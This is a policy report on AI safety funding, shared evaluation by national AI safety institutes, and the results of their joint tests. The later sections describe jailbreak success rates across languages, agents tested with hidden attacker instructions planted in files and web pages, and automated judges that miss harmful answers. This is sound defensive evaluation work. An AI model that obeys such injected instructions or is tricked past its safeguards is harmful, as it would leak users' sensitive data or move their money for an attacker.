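Companies probably spend too little on AI safety, because a developer pays the whole cost of slowing down or doing extra safety research while much of the benefit goes to other people. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, calls this a market failure and argues that philanthropy is too limited to correct it. The group points to the US National Institutes of Health as a precedent for public funding, since its funding increased biotechnology patents without crowding out private investment.

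Competition makes the problem worse. The economist Charles Jones told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that each company stays in the race because it expects the race to continue whatever it does and believes it is safer than its rivals. Anthropic's filing is consistent with this. Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the company will accept outside evaluators even if its rivals do not, but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

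This suggests that companies spend less on safety than would be best for everyone. Estimating how much less requires knowing what additional safety spending would achieve.

### Proposals for a fixed share

In July 2023 OpenAI pledged that over the next four years it would use 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then for research on aligning superintelligent AI. It dissolved the team responsible for this research in May 2024.

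In October 2023 a group of researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two founders of modern machine learning, called on companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They repeated the call in the journal *Science* in 2024. Their proposal was broader than OpenAI's pledge because it covered whole research budgets, not only compute, and included work on ethical use.

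Three years later, the call has had little visible effect on how companies divide their research. Anthropic's 6 percent of research compute is less than a fifth of the proposed share, although the share might be higher if salaries were counted. In September 2026 six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment and to have independent auditors assess their controls. Gan points out that the accord does not specify an amount of compute for safety research.

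In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed minimum shares of compute for customers and for transparent safety research, together with a monthly ceiling on risk. Jones has suggested taxing GPUs, the chips used for most AI computing, to pay for safety research. The government could collect this tax without deciding which of a company's projects count as safety, but it would have to decide what counts when it spent the money.

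### RAND's break-even analysis

In March 2026 the research organisation RAND published a study of whether a major national investment in research on trustworthy AI would pay for itself. RAND used break-even analysis across a range of plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs, according to the summary in Society Speaks' *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering in betrouwbaarheid* (2026).

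In a break-even analysis, the analyst calculates how much harm the research would have to prevent to cover its cost, then judges whether that much seems likely. This avoids having to predict how well the research will work. A $10 billion programme, for example, would break even if it made a possible $1 trillion loss one percentage point less likely. For a $10 trillion loss, a tenth of a percentage point would be enough. If the research had only a 50% chance of succeeding, success would have to reduce the risk by twice as much.

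The method is useful when experts disagree about probabilities, because readers can use their own estimates. But a very large possible loss makes almost any programme look worthwhile. The method also compares the programme with doing nothing, when the real alternative may be a cheaper programme or a different use of the same money.

Another RAND paper, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), considers how the cost of AI accidents would reduce a country's gains from the technology. Jackson argues that even modest advantages in resilience could compound into a competitive edge. If so, a safety programme could have benefits even if it never prevented a catastrophe.

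### Gan's model of moving compute to safety

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks who should give up the compute if a company is to do more safety research. In his model a company divides its compute between capability research (a share *x*), safety research (*s*) and customers (*i*), so that *x* + *s* + *i* = 1. Its total compute, *K*, doubles every six months. Three relationships determine the risk:

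- Capability, *F*, rises from 0 to 1 at the speed φ(*F*) × √(*xK*). The factor φ grows tenfold along the way, because better models do research faster. The square root means that halving the research share slows progress by about 29 percent, not by half.
- Safety knowledge, *S*, grows each month in proportion to ½ + ½√(*s*/0.05). Half of what the company would learn with a 5 percent safety share needs no dedicated compute, for example because it comes from studying models already in use.
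- The danger in each month is [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × speed] × e^(−*S*). Here *h* is the danger of having a model of a given capability for another month, and *k* is the danger of each step to a stronger one. Knowledge reduces both.

The total danger over the whole period is *H*, and the probability of catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control over AI, is 1 − e^(−*H*).

Most of the numbers come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. It begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends 18 months later, when AI outperforms top human experts at almost everything. At full speed, the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent. Gan sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce this probability to 40 percent. He presents the results as consequences of these judgments, not as estimates of the real risk.

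A regulator then tries to minimize the chance of catastrophe within two limits. Customers may lose at most 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received during the 18 months, or about two months' worth. No advance in capability may be delayed by more than a year.

| Policy | Capability research | Safety research | Customers | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
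| Full speed | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75% |
| Customers give up a constant share | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 57.7% |
| Customers give up more at first | 50% | 25.8%, then 5% | 24.2%, then 45% | 52.1% |
| Capability research gives up a constant share* | 40.7% | 14.3% | 45% | 54.8% |

*If customers could not use more than 45 percent of the compute.

Safety research helps most when it is done early, because knowledge gained then reduces all the later danger. In the third policy, safety returns to 5 percent once capability is 30 percent of the way to its endpoint. Until then, safety receives about a third of all research compute, close to the share that Bengio and Hinton's group proposed. Afterwards it receives about 9 percent. In Gan's scenario, a third is therefore a reasonable share at the beginning but too rigid as a permanent rule.

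Whether customers or capability research should give up the compute depends on whether customers could immediately use the compute that research no longer needs when the period ends. If they could, delay would harm them a great deal, and taking compute from them during the period does less harm. If they could not, slowing capability research does less harm. The balance also shifts toward slowing research when it already takes more than about 64 percent of compute, because a slight slowdown then causes little delay. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 put research's share at 73 percent, so Gan concludes that the company's extra safety compute should come from capability research. That conclusion is uncertain because the 73 percent includes free users and internal use.

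The finding that more safety compute lowers the risk depends less on the starting probability than one might expect. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, the best early-weighted policy reduces it to about 14 percent. But the model assumes that the danger ends when AI reaches the endpoint. If the danger continues at its final level and declines only as knowledge grows, the chance of catastrophe is 99.98 percent at full speed and 99.25 percent with the extra safety research. Gan also models a single regulated company and represents its rivals only by the one-year limit on delay.

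### Objections to raising the safety share

Some safety work makes models more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, developed partly to make AI follow people's intentions, also made chatbots much more useful and helped to sell them. Gan tests this by letting safety research speed up capability. The policies still reduce risk in most of these cases, but a regulator who does not know about the effect chooses a noticeably worse policy. It matters much less if the regulator does not know how productive safety research is.

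A fixed share for safety research is also difficult to enforce. An inspector can detect large amounts of compute, and a cloud provider can tell training from inference, but neither can easily tell safety research from capability research. A company that had to reach 33 percent could relabel existing projects as safety research. Regulators would need staff who understand the research well enough to dispute the labels.

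A shortage of people or good ideas may also limit what more money can achieve. Returns diminish quickly in Gan's model, where raising the safety share from 5 to 10 percent increases learning by only about a fifth. Proposed topics are plentiful. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked specialists which research on AI reliability and security should come first, and described the need as urgent. But there may not be enough people to do this research, since the institutes' difficulty in hiring suggests that experienced researchers are scarce.

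AI may ease that shortage of researchers. IT之家 reported that by August 2026 Anthropic's model Claude was leading about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work, up from less than 1 percent in February. If models can do safety research too, extra compute can partly replace researchers. But the same models would also speed up capability research, so safety research would gain on it only if it received a larger share of the models' work.

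Spending on capability and safety need not be equal. Even with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, capability research gets more than three times as much compute as safety research under Gan's constant customer-funded policy. The two amounts come close to equal only when customers give up about 69 percent of their services during the period, six times as much as in his main case.

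## What would pooling save, and when is duplication useful?

Sharing saves the most on things that are expensive to make and cheap to copy, such as the questions and software for testing a model. It saves less on running the tests. But if institutes all use the same test, they will all miss whatever it fails to detect. This is a reason to share testing equipment but keep at least two separately designed tests for each serious risk.

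### Building a test once

Brookings' *Strengthening international cooperation on AI* argued that without cooperation, governments would duplicate each other's investments in AI and each would be worse off. That argument was mainly about developing AI, which benefits from scale in data, computing capacity and talent. In *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) applied similar reasoning to testing. They proposed that institutes share evaluation software and some results, and warned that having an institute in every country might be wasteful duplication. Several countries could share a regional institute instead.

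The argument holds if institutes want to measure roughly the same thing and if adapting a test costs less than writing a new one. Both conditions are plausible for tests of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, but less so for tests of whether it can help someone commit fraud, because fraud depends on local languages and banks.

UK AISI already gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes this as a way to share evaluation capacity even where governments do not share authority.

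To show how much money is at stake, the illustration below assumes that a set of tests (a suite) costs $24.6 million to build and $13.7 million a year to run. Both figures are borrowed from the Institute for Progress's costing of a fully equipped American institute.

| First-year cost, millions of dollars | Ten institutes working alone | Ten institutes sharing one suite |
|---|---|---|
| Building | 246.0 | 24.6 |
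| Running | 137.0 | 137.0 |
| Total | 383.0 | 161.6, plus adaptation and coordination |

Sharing saves money as long as adaptation and coordination cost less than $221.4 million in total, which is what the other nine institutes would spend if each built its own suite for $24.6 million. Translating questions and adjusting software should cost far less than that.

The annual saving depends on how long a suite lasts. It would be $221.4 million if the institutes had to rebuild the suite every year, but would average about $44 million if they could use it for five years. The $24.6 million estimate for building a suite is probably too high, because the Institute for Progress gave that figure as an annual budget that includes work on standards.

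Smaller institutes, such as Canada's, could not spend $38.3 million a year on testing. On its own, such an institute would build a smaller test suite or none, so sharing gives it a better test rather than saving it money.

A more expensive institute would not necessarily save more by sharing. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a Federation of American Scientists proposal for an enlarged CAISI, estimates a set-up cost of $155–275 million and a running cost of $67–155 million a year. If nine institutes avoided that set-up cost, they would save $1.4–2.5 billion in total. But the proposed centre needs high-security computing facilities with limited capacity, so institutes sharing them would have to take turns or buy more chips.

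In the original example, the ten institutes could save another $123.3 million a year if one of them ran the suite and the other nine accepted its results. All ten would then depend on one institute's access and skill as well as on one test.

### Safety knowledge as a public good

A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can be stopped from using. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, argue that much knowledge about AI safety fits this description. If one institute works out how to detect that a model is hiding its abilities, every country can benefit from the method. But governments, like companies, tend to count only their own benefit when deciding what to spend, and each may hope that others will pay, so safety may be underfunded by default. *International Institutions for Advanced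 AI* (2023) reaches the same conclusion and proposes a joint international research project as a remedy.

Suppose a study would cost $50 million and be worth $30 million to each of ten countries. Together they would gain $300 million, but none of them would pay for it alone. If each contributed $5 million, all ten would benefit. But each would do even better by free riding, which means letting the other nine pay.

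Free riding does not always stop the work. Blomquist and colleagues point out that some states may have enough at stake to provide a public good whatever others do. Economists call a group with such a member a privileged group. If the study cost $20 million, any one of the ten countries would gain by paying for all of it, and would lose nothing when the others used the results. A rich country may therefore build cheap, widely useful tools without any agreement. Expensive projects are more likely to go unfunded, as are studies of risks that mainly affect poorer countries.

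Adan, Guest and Araujo suggest joint funding, which could also help members with few resources take part. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* proposes an incentive to contribute. The joint project would publish its safety findings for everyone, but member states could jointly own its commercially valuable inventions or license them cheaply.

The public-good argument is weaker for knowledge that also helps to build more powerful AI. Adan, Guest and Araujo expect institutes to hold back details of a model's architecture and some techniques for drawing out its abilities, because a rival could use them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of an international meeting of scientists, claims only that all nations and companies have an interest in sharing "certain" safety research and information, even with competitors. Its examples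 include risk evaluations, risk-management standards and some verification methods.

### Making scarce experts go further

Experts are scarce, and their time is not a public good, because a biologist who spends a week on Kenya's tests cannot spend the same week on Singapore's. Institutes can extend experts' reach mainly by sharing what the experts produce, such as software, methods and training. Lending staff moves the shortage from one institute to another, unless the borrowed expert trains the host institute's own staff.

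Borgogno and Perrazzelli, writing on the economics site ProMarket, argue that the authorities that supervise markets should share expertise, because they have limited budgets and put their core duties first, which makes it impractical for each to deal with AI independently. They would start within each country. In Britain, for example, the regulators for data protection, competition, communications and finance already coordinate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. On this view, international sharing builds on national expertise and does not replace it.

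### Fewer requests and fewer places to escape

AI companies also have reasons to want coordination. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that companies will not want to give governments slightly different information in a dozen ways, or wait through repeated evaluations that yield the same evidence. In an extreme case, incompatible rules could force a developer to carry out several expensive training runs. According to Brookings, the cost of complying with different rules falls hardest on smaller firms.

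This argument applies only where the requests overlap. Even then, governments could agree on one form and one timetable for access while their institutes kept designing different tests. Adan, Guest and Araujo warn, however, that a developer may be less willing to give an institute voluntary access if it knows the results will circulate widely.

Common rules would also make it harder to move an activity to wherever the rules are weakest, a practice known as regulatory arbitrage. Governments want assurance that others will not undercut them, and differences between laws can be large. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* puts the computing thresholds of several regimes at around 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would exceed only the EU's threshold.

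Companies cannot always escape regulation by moving abroad, however. A company that relocated would still be subject to the EU AI Act unless it also gave up its European customers. Arbitrage is a bigger problem where harm crosses borders more easily than the law does. For example, someone could use a model released under weak rules in one country to attack computers in another.

Pooling can save money with few participants, because one country can build a test that everyone uses. Preventing regulatory arbitrage takes much wider participation, since all the countries where a frontier developer might operate would have to agree on common rules. Those rules would also have to be strong, because a weak common standard would leave companies no need to look for weaker rules elsewhere.

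### The value of a second test

Suppose a test misses a dangerous flaw with probability 0.3. If two institutes design such tests and their errors are unrelated, the probability that both tests miss the flaw is 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09. If the second institute copies the first one's test, the probability stays at 0.3. Repeating the test may reveal that someone ran it wrongly, but not that the test itself has a gap.

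Most pairs of tests fall somewhere between these cases. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, use a standard formula for the probability that two fallible checks both fail. When each check misses a flaw with probability *p*, the formula is:

Probability that both miss = *p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*)

Here *r* is the correlation between the misses, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. At *r* = 0.5 the result is 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21, or 0.195. The second test then catches about a third of what the first one misses, whereas an independent test would catch 70 percent.

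Further tests add little if they all share the same weakness. Ghanem and Al-Bander model the correlation between misses as coming from common causes. Sometimes every test that shares a component, such as the same underlying AI model, misses a flaw for the same reason. Otherwise, each test has a separate chance of missing it. If each test has a 30 percent overall chance of missing a flaw (*p* = 0.3) and the correlation between misses is 0.5 (*r* = 0.5), the common cause would make every test miss the flaw about 17.6 percent of the time. Adding more such tests could not reduce the miss rate below that.

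The next table combines these probabilities with the costs in the earlier illustration. Its figures apply if the ten institutes divide the suites among themselves, test each model with every suite, and share what they find. They exclude adaptation and coordination.

| Separately designed suites | First-year cost | Chance that all miss, if errors are unrelated | Chance that all miss, if *r* = 0.5 |
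|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $161.6 million | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | $186.2 million | 9% | 19.5% |
| 3 | $210.8 million | 2.7% | 17.9% |
| 10 | $383.0 million | less than 0.001% | 17.6% |

A second suite looks like good value because, for $24.6 million, it reduces the chance of missing the flaw by 10.5 percentage points even when the suites' errors are fairly strongly correlated. Going from three suites to ten costs another $172.2 million and, at the same correlation, reduces that chance by only 0.3 of a percentage point. The institutes would do more good by spending some of that money on making the second and third suites as different as possible.

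The real miss rate is unknown, because nobody can count the flaws that every test has missed. Extra tests also produce more false alarms. If each of two unrelated tests wrongly flagged a safe model 5 percent of the time, at least one would flag it almost 10 percent of the time. The institutes would need staff to investigate cases where the tests disagreed.

### How independent separate tests are in practice

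Separate teams often make the same mistakes. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson asked students at two American universities to write a program from the same specification without discussing it with each other. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers then ran the 27 programs on a million test cases.

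Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were correct more than 99.9 percent of the time. But several programs failed on the same case far more often than expected by chance, and some cases caused eight programs to fail. The programmers had also named similar parts of the task as the hardest. Institutes that work from the same description of a risk could likewise overlook the same things, even if they never see each other's tests.

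Language models that grade answers seem to have a similar problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to decide how two sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. He compared their answers on 1,000 items with the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, but if their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one. The models' majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, barely better than the best single model at 71.8 percent. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94 percent.

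Kohli measured an average correlation of 0.39 between the models' errors. He calculated the equivalent number of independent votes with a formula from survey statistics, *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), where *n* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only about 2.6, and at *r* = 0.5 the limit is two.

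These results come from short language tasks, and the correlation may be different in tests of dangerous capabilities. Still, if ten institutes write their own questions but use the same model to mark the answers, they have less independent evidence than they appear to. Using graders from different companies may help only a little. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) recommends finding out what evaluations have in common before treating their agreement as confirmation. Institutes could make this possible by publishing the grader, data sources and software behind each result.

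### What to share and what to keep separate

Computing power is a good candidate for sharing because it is expensive and has little effect on what a test looks for. Software for running tests is also a good candidate. A bug in shared software would affect everyone who uses it, but more people might notice it. Rerunning a sample of tests on different software would catch some of the bugs they miss.

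Sharing data needs more care. Institutes can share background material, such as examples of dangerous answers or records of how models behaved, and each can write different tests from it. If they share the finished questions and answer key, they also share any mistakes in them, so each institute should keep some questions of its own.

Test design is worth duplicating, including which routes to harm the testers consider, how hard they try to draw out an ability, and what they count as a failure. A gap in the design is hard to notice because the test produces a reassuring result rather than an error. Teams should also interpret results separately at first, and write down their conclusions before comparing them. Any disagreement then shows where to look again, and agreement is stronger evidence than it would be if one team had read the other's conclusion first.

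Shared computing power can still make an institute dependent on whoever supplies it. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined twelve evaluation projects in Africa, recording who designed each evaluation and who controlled the computing power, data, funding and model access. African teams that designed the evaluation but did not control these resources had at most partial independence. Only two projects, Sunbird and SAfriSenti, controlled both the design and the resources and reached a high level of independence.

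Twelve cases are too few for a statistical conclusion, and the link is partly a matter of definition, because the researchers count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence. Still, an evaluator whose supplier can withdraw access has a reason to avoid unwelcome findings. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues recommend written terms that last several years, direct access to models, and the right to publish separately and to keep using shared tools and datasets. With those protections, an institute could reach its own conclusions while using someone else's computers.

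### Dividing the work between countries

Institutes could save more by specialising. One might concentrate on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and another on testing whether models help people with biology. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests this could be more efficient than every institute spending a little on every risk. Private evaluators already specialise. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Apollo Research focuses on deception, Transluce on evaluations that examine a model's internal workings, and SecureBio on biological risks.

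A country that gives up a subject entirely may be unable to spot a mistake in the specialist's report, or to manage if the specialist stops sharing. Governments may also restrict the most sensitive results to countries with which they already exchange intelligence, as Adan, Guest and Araujo expect for some work on national security. A country outside that group could then lose access to the expertise it had chosen not to build.

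Pure specialisation also brings back the problem of relying on one test. Suppose ten institutes face ten areas of risk. If each takes one area, no other institute checks its test design. If each works in depth on two, every area can have two institutes, and each institute still covers only a fifth of the field. Having a second institute in each area costs more, but it provides an independent test and a replacement if the first withdraws.

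Each country would still need a small team that could rerun other institutes' tests and explain the results to its government. Each would also need to keep knowledge that others are unlikely to supply, such as how a model performs in its languages or what an attack on its power grid would involve.

### Dominance and slow agreement

The country that builds the best shared test may decide what everyone measures. The Institute for Progress wants a larger CAISI to help American standards become "the global default". Adopting those standards would save other countries money, but they might favour American companies or neglect harms that matter more elsewhere. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues argue that when outsiders set the framework, African evaluators cannot determine what counts as harm where they work. A single standard would also spread any mistake in the American approach to every country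 that adopted it.

A country with no tests of its own could adopt American ones, modify them and add others, which would be better than refusing them. Brookings argues that governments can cooperate without complete harmonisation by agreeing on basic principles and competing to find the best solutions. For joint tests, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues propose that each participant lead the work on at least one category of harm or family of tasks, including how to score it. That would spread control more widely, although the institutes with the most money would probably still do most of the work.

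Agreement among many countries can also be slow, and new members may have less expertise or weaker cybersecurity. Adan, Guest and Araujo would address these problems with tiers of membership. Countries with established institutes would vote and have full access to shared resources, while others would join working groups and see selected material. The leading institutes could then move faster, but the other countries would have less influence over the tests they use.

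Delay matters less for shared tools than for common rules. An institute can release software without everyone's approval, and others can adopt it when they are ready. Governments must agree on a common rule against dangerous releases before it can take effect, and while they negotiate, companies can keep releasing models under the weakest law available.

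## What have the institutes' joint tests found, and who controls them?

Members of the Network ran three joint testing exercises between October 2024 and July 2025. They found that two careful institutes can give the same model clearly different scores, and can often learn why by exchanging code and records. The institutes that led the exercises also ran most of the tests. Kenya and Canada contributed translation and analysis, and Kenya also wrote new tasks, but neither is on record as running a model. None of the exercises appears to have changed a rule or a model's release. Adan and colleagues, who studied how the members divided the work, had found no later published exercise by October 2026.

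| | Pilot, November 2024 | Languages and cybersecurity, February 2025 | Agents, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead institutes | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, UK | Singapore, UK |
| Models tested | Llama-3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 (27B) | Two for fraud and leaks, two for hacking, all unnamed |
| Tasks | School mathematics, reading, multilingual questions | Harmful requests, hacking | Fraud, leaks of sensitive information, hacking |
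| Languages | 14 in one of the tests | 10 | 9 for fraud and leaks |

### The pilot

CAISI, UK AISI and Singapore's institute began their joint testing with Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, they chose public tests that were probably too easy to separate strong models because they wanted to learn about joint testing rather than about Llama. Each team recorded its settings, and their technical staff met weekly. They used two software platforms, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot.

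One test was GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems for schoolchildren. Singapore first measured an accuracy of 89.9 percent, Britain 94.8 percent and the United States 96.4 percent. All three teams had shown the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams had even used the same eight examples. The teams exchanged code, read the model's answers together and traced the differences to the limit on answer length and to the code that picks the final number out of the text. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2 percent, so the error rate it first measured, 10.1 percent, was more than two and a half times the corrected rate of 3.8 percent.

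The teams also used SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes questions the passage does not answer, so a model can lose marks by making up an answer. They chose to write their prompts differently for this test. The F1 score combines the share of the model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers it finds.

| Institute | Worked examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | F1 score |
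|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 0 | No | Basic | 73.3 |
| Singapore | 4 | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| US | 0 | Yes | Detailed | 82.7 |

CAISI had spent longer on getting good answers out of the model, and its score was more than nine points above Britain's. Nobody had made a mistake this time, but CAISI had changed the reasoning and the instructions together, so the results do not show how much each contributed.

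CAISI alone ran the multilingual test, in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. However, CAISI's examples of reasoning were all in English, which may explain some of the gap. Members concluded that they needed native speakers and used them in the next exercise.

### Harmful requests in ten languages

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how nine members tested whether models' safeguards work outside English. The ten languages were Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The full English set had 699 prompts about privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts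 in all, usually by correcting a machine translation.

Singapore tested both models in every language. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and speakers of each language then checked its judgments. Australia and Japan repeated the tests in Mandarin and Japanese on their own systems.

People judged 85.1 percent of one model's answers acceptable on average, and 73.7 percent of the other's. The report does not identify which model got which score. Safeguards in other languages were generally slightly weaker than in English, and weakest against jailbreaking. Japan's team found that jailbreaks succeeded against one model 63.7 percent of the time in Japanese and 26.3 percent in English. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in several other languages.

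Translation sometimes changed the test. When an English prompt asked a model to "forge" someone's handwriting, the Malay version used a word closer to "copy", which sounds innocent. Canada's team, which reviewed the Cantonese answers from the viewpoint of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, found that one prompt about infringing copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer made sense, because the poem has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016.

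UK AISI led separate hacking tests on Mistral Large. It ran Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking challenges, and a private French set, with ten attempts at each task. Japan and South Korea translated the tasks to see whether the language affected the model's hacking ability. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, a February 2025 summary by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, gives lessons about method but no scores for these tests. One lesson was that agreeing on the prompts beforehand, which the teams had not done in the pilot, saved time when they compared results.

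### Fraud, leaks and hacking by agents

*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on the Network's largest exercise, which tested models working as agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and UK AISI led the work on hacking.

To test for fraud and leaks, the members prepared 156 tasks in each of nine languages, dropping Cantonese and Malay from the earlier list and adding Hindi. The tools were simulated, so an agent could try to send money or email without affecting anyone. In some tasks the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. In others the request was innocent, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction from an attacker. A few requests were merely risky, such as when two possible recipients of an email had the same name.

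Singapore ran two models as agents and used two others as judges. Speakers of each language then labelled every result as a pass or a fail.

| | Average across languages | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Passes, larger closed model | 46% | 33–57% |
| Passes, smaller open model | 23% | 14–35% |
| Disagreement with people, larger closed judge | not given | 15–36% |
| Disagreement with people, smaller open judge | not given | 23–41% |

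These pass rates are well below those in the earlier language exercise, and Seah and colleagues suggest that agents may be harder to make safe than chatbots. The comparison is weak because the models, tasks and scoring all changed.

The pass rates also mix safety with competence. An agent failed if it refused an innocent request or could not use the tools, and in English about 30 percent of innocent tasks failed because the agent had trouble carrying them out. An agent could also pass through incompetence. In tests for leaks of sensitive information, the smaller model scored eight points higher in Farsi than in English. Canada's team suspected that the model was worse at following an attacker's instructions in Farsi, and expected agents to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable. France's team concluded that an overall pass rate is extremely hard to interpret, and recommended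 reporting each kind of situation separately.

The results also have a sampling error of about eight points either way, given 156 tasks and a pass rate near 50 percent, so a gap of a few points between two languages is weak evidence of a real difference. Singapore ran each combination of model and language only once.

For the hacking tests, UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two open models, labelled E and F, on Cybench and on 79 tasks from an easier set called Intercode. In each task, the agent has to find hidden text by exploiting a weakness in a system. CAISI did not take part, but the teams used its published version of Cybench. Before the teams changed the prompts, Model E succeeded in 67.5 percent of Intercode attempts and 10.5 percent of Cybench attempts, while Model F succeeded in 56.5 percent and 8.2 percent. The teams then changed one part of the set-up at a time to see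 what difference it made.

### Why the same model can get different scores

Two institutes testing a model under the same name may be testing slightly different systems, because one cloud provider may run a compressed version or accept only shorter inputs. In its 2026 guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore advises evaluators to check a few results against the developer's published scores before starting a full test.

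The prompts also differed. CAISI's longer instructions were associated with a higher score in the pilot, but extra instructions did not help the hacking agents. When the teams told Model E to reason in more detail, its Intercode score fell from 67.5 to 62.0 percent, but the prompt had no significant effect on either model in a fuller statistical analysis. An institute therefore has to test prompts on each new model rather than assume that the most elaborate one will work best.

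The models' settings also affected the results. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is. Raising it from 0.55 to 1.15 reduced Model E's average Intercode score by about 39 percent but made little difference to Model F. Seah and colleagues swap the two models in their list of key findings, but their detailed scores support the version given here. High temperatures probably had less effect on Model F because two of its other settings excluded unlikely words. Two institutes could therefore use the same temperature and still test a model differently if they didn't also agree on these other settings.

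Limits on how much text a model can process can also affect test results. Each hacking agent could use 2.5 million tokens, the small units in which models read and write text, per attempt. Model E ran out on about 81 percent of its failed Cybench attempts, but doubling the limit produced almost no more successes because the model kept repeating approaches that had already failed. Model F often ended unsuccessful attempts long before reaching the limit. The finding that a higher limit made little difference may not apply to stronger models. The Network's guidance refers evaluators to UK AISI research that found higher success rates on cyber tasks with larger token limits.

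An agent's score also depends on its tools and test environment. When the teams removed the tool for running Python programs, both agents found other ways to run Python, but they used far more tokens. Faults in the test environment cast more doubt on the scores. The instructions for one Intercode task referred to a file as encrypt.txt when its name was encrypt.py, and this mistake alone caused four of ten attempts to fail. A search for error messages found what may be similar faults in 13 percent of Model E's failed Intercode attempts and 40 percent of Model F's. Some of those tasks were still solvable, but an institute that had fixed the faults would probably have reported higher scores.

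The number of attempts can greatly change a result. If an agent has a 20 percent chance of solving a task on each attempt, its average score is 20 percent, but its chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. The average describes how reliable the agent is, while the second figure is more relevant to an attacker who needs to succeed only once. In the exercise, Model F had mixed results on 57 percent of the Intercode tasks, solving them on some attempts and failing on others. Uncertainty about its average score fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

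Finally, two institutes can score the same answers differently. In the language exercise, Japan's team compared the automated judge with human reviewers on 800 Japanese answers, 400 from each model. The reviewers rated 111 answers unacceptable (13.9 percent), while the judge flagged only 52 (6.5 percent), all of them among the 111. If the reviewers were right, an institute that relied on this judge would have reported less than half the true rate.

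The judge often accepted an answer because it began with a warning, even though harmful advice followed. In the agent exercise, both judges treated a request to move money out of stolen accounts as innocent. Human reviewers also disagreed with each other. The French reviewer thought an answer about disabling copyright protection had enough detail to help an offender, but the English reviewer, shown a similar answer, did not.

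Most of these differences are easy to deal with once an institute knows about them, but they are hard to notice because a score doesn't show that a file had the wrong name or that the judge missed half of the harmful answers. In the pilot, the institutes noticed the problem because three of them ran the same test and compared their scores. In the agent exercise, they mostly divided the work, which let them try more variations but gave them fewer chances to catch one another's mistakes.

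### What the Network now asks of evaluators

The Network's eight points of consensus from February 2026 go beyond clear objectives and repeatable results. As the AI Security Institute reported, members also agreed that evaluators should:

- decide whether they want to measure a model's best performance or its ordinary performance, and set up the test accordingly
- check the quality of their results, for example by reading transcripts
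- describe each evaluation separately in their reports
- make the main findings clear to people who are not specialists

They left open the use of risk models, what to do first when money is short, how much to publish, how flexible a standard report should be, and how to test a complete AI system, not only the model inside it.

Three members later wrote papers on these questions, according to the AI Security Institute. France's institute advised evaluators to ask first what decision their results could change, and to run a light test before a detailed one. Canada's institute argued for publishing as much as possible while withholding dangerous details, such as data on chemical or biological weapons. Singapore's institute looked at how to build realistic tests of whole systems.

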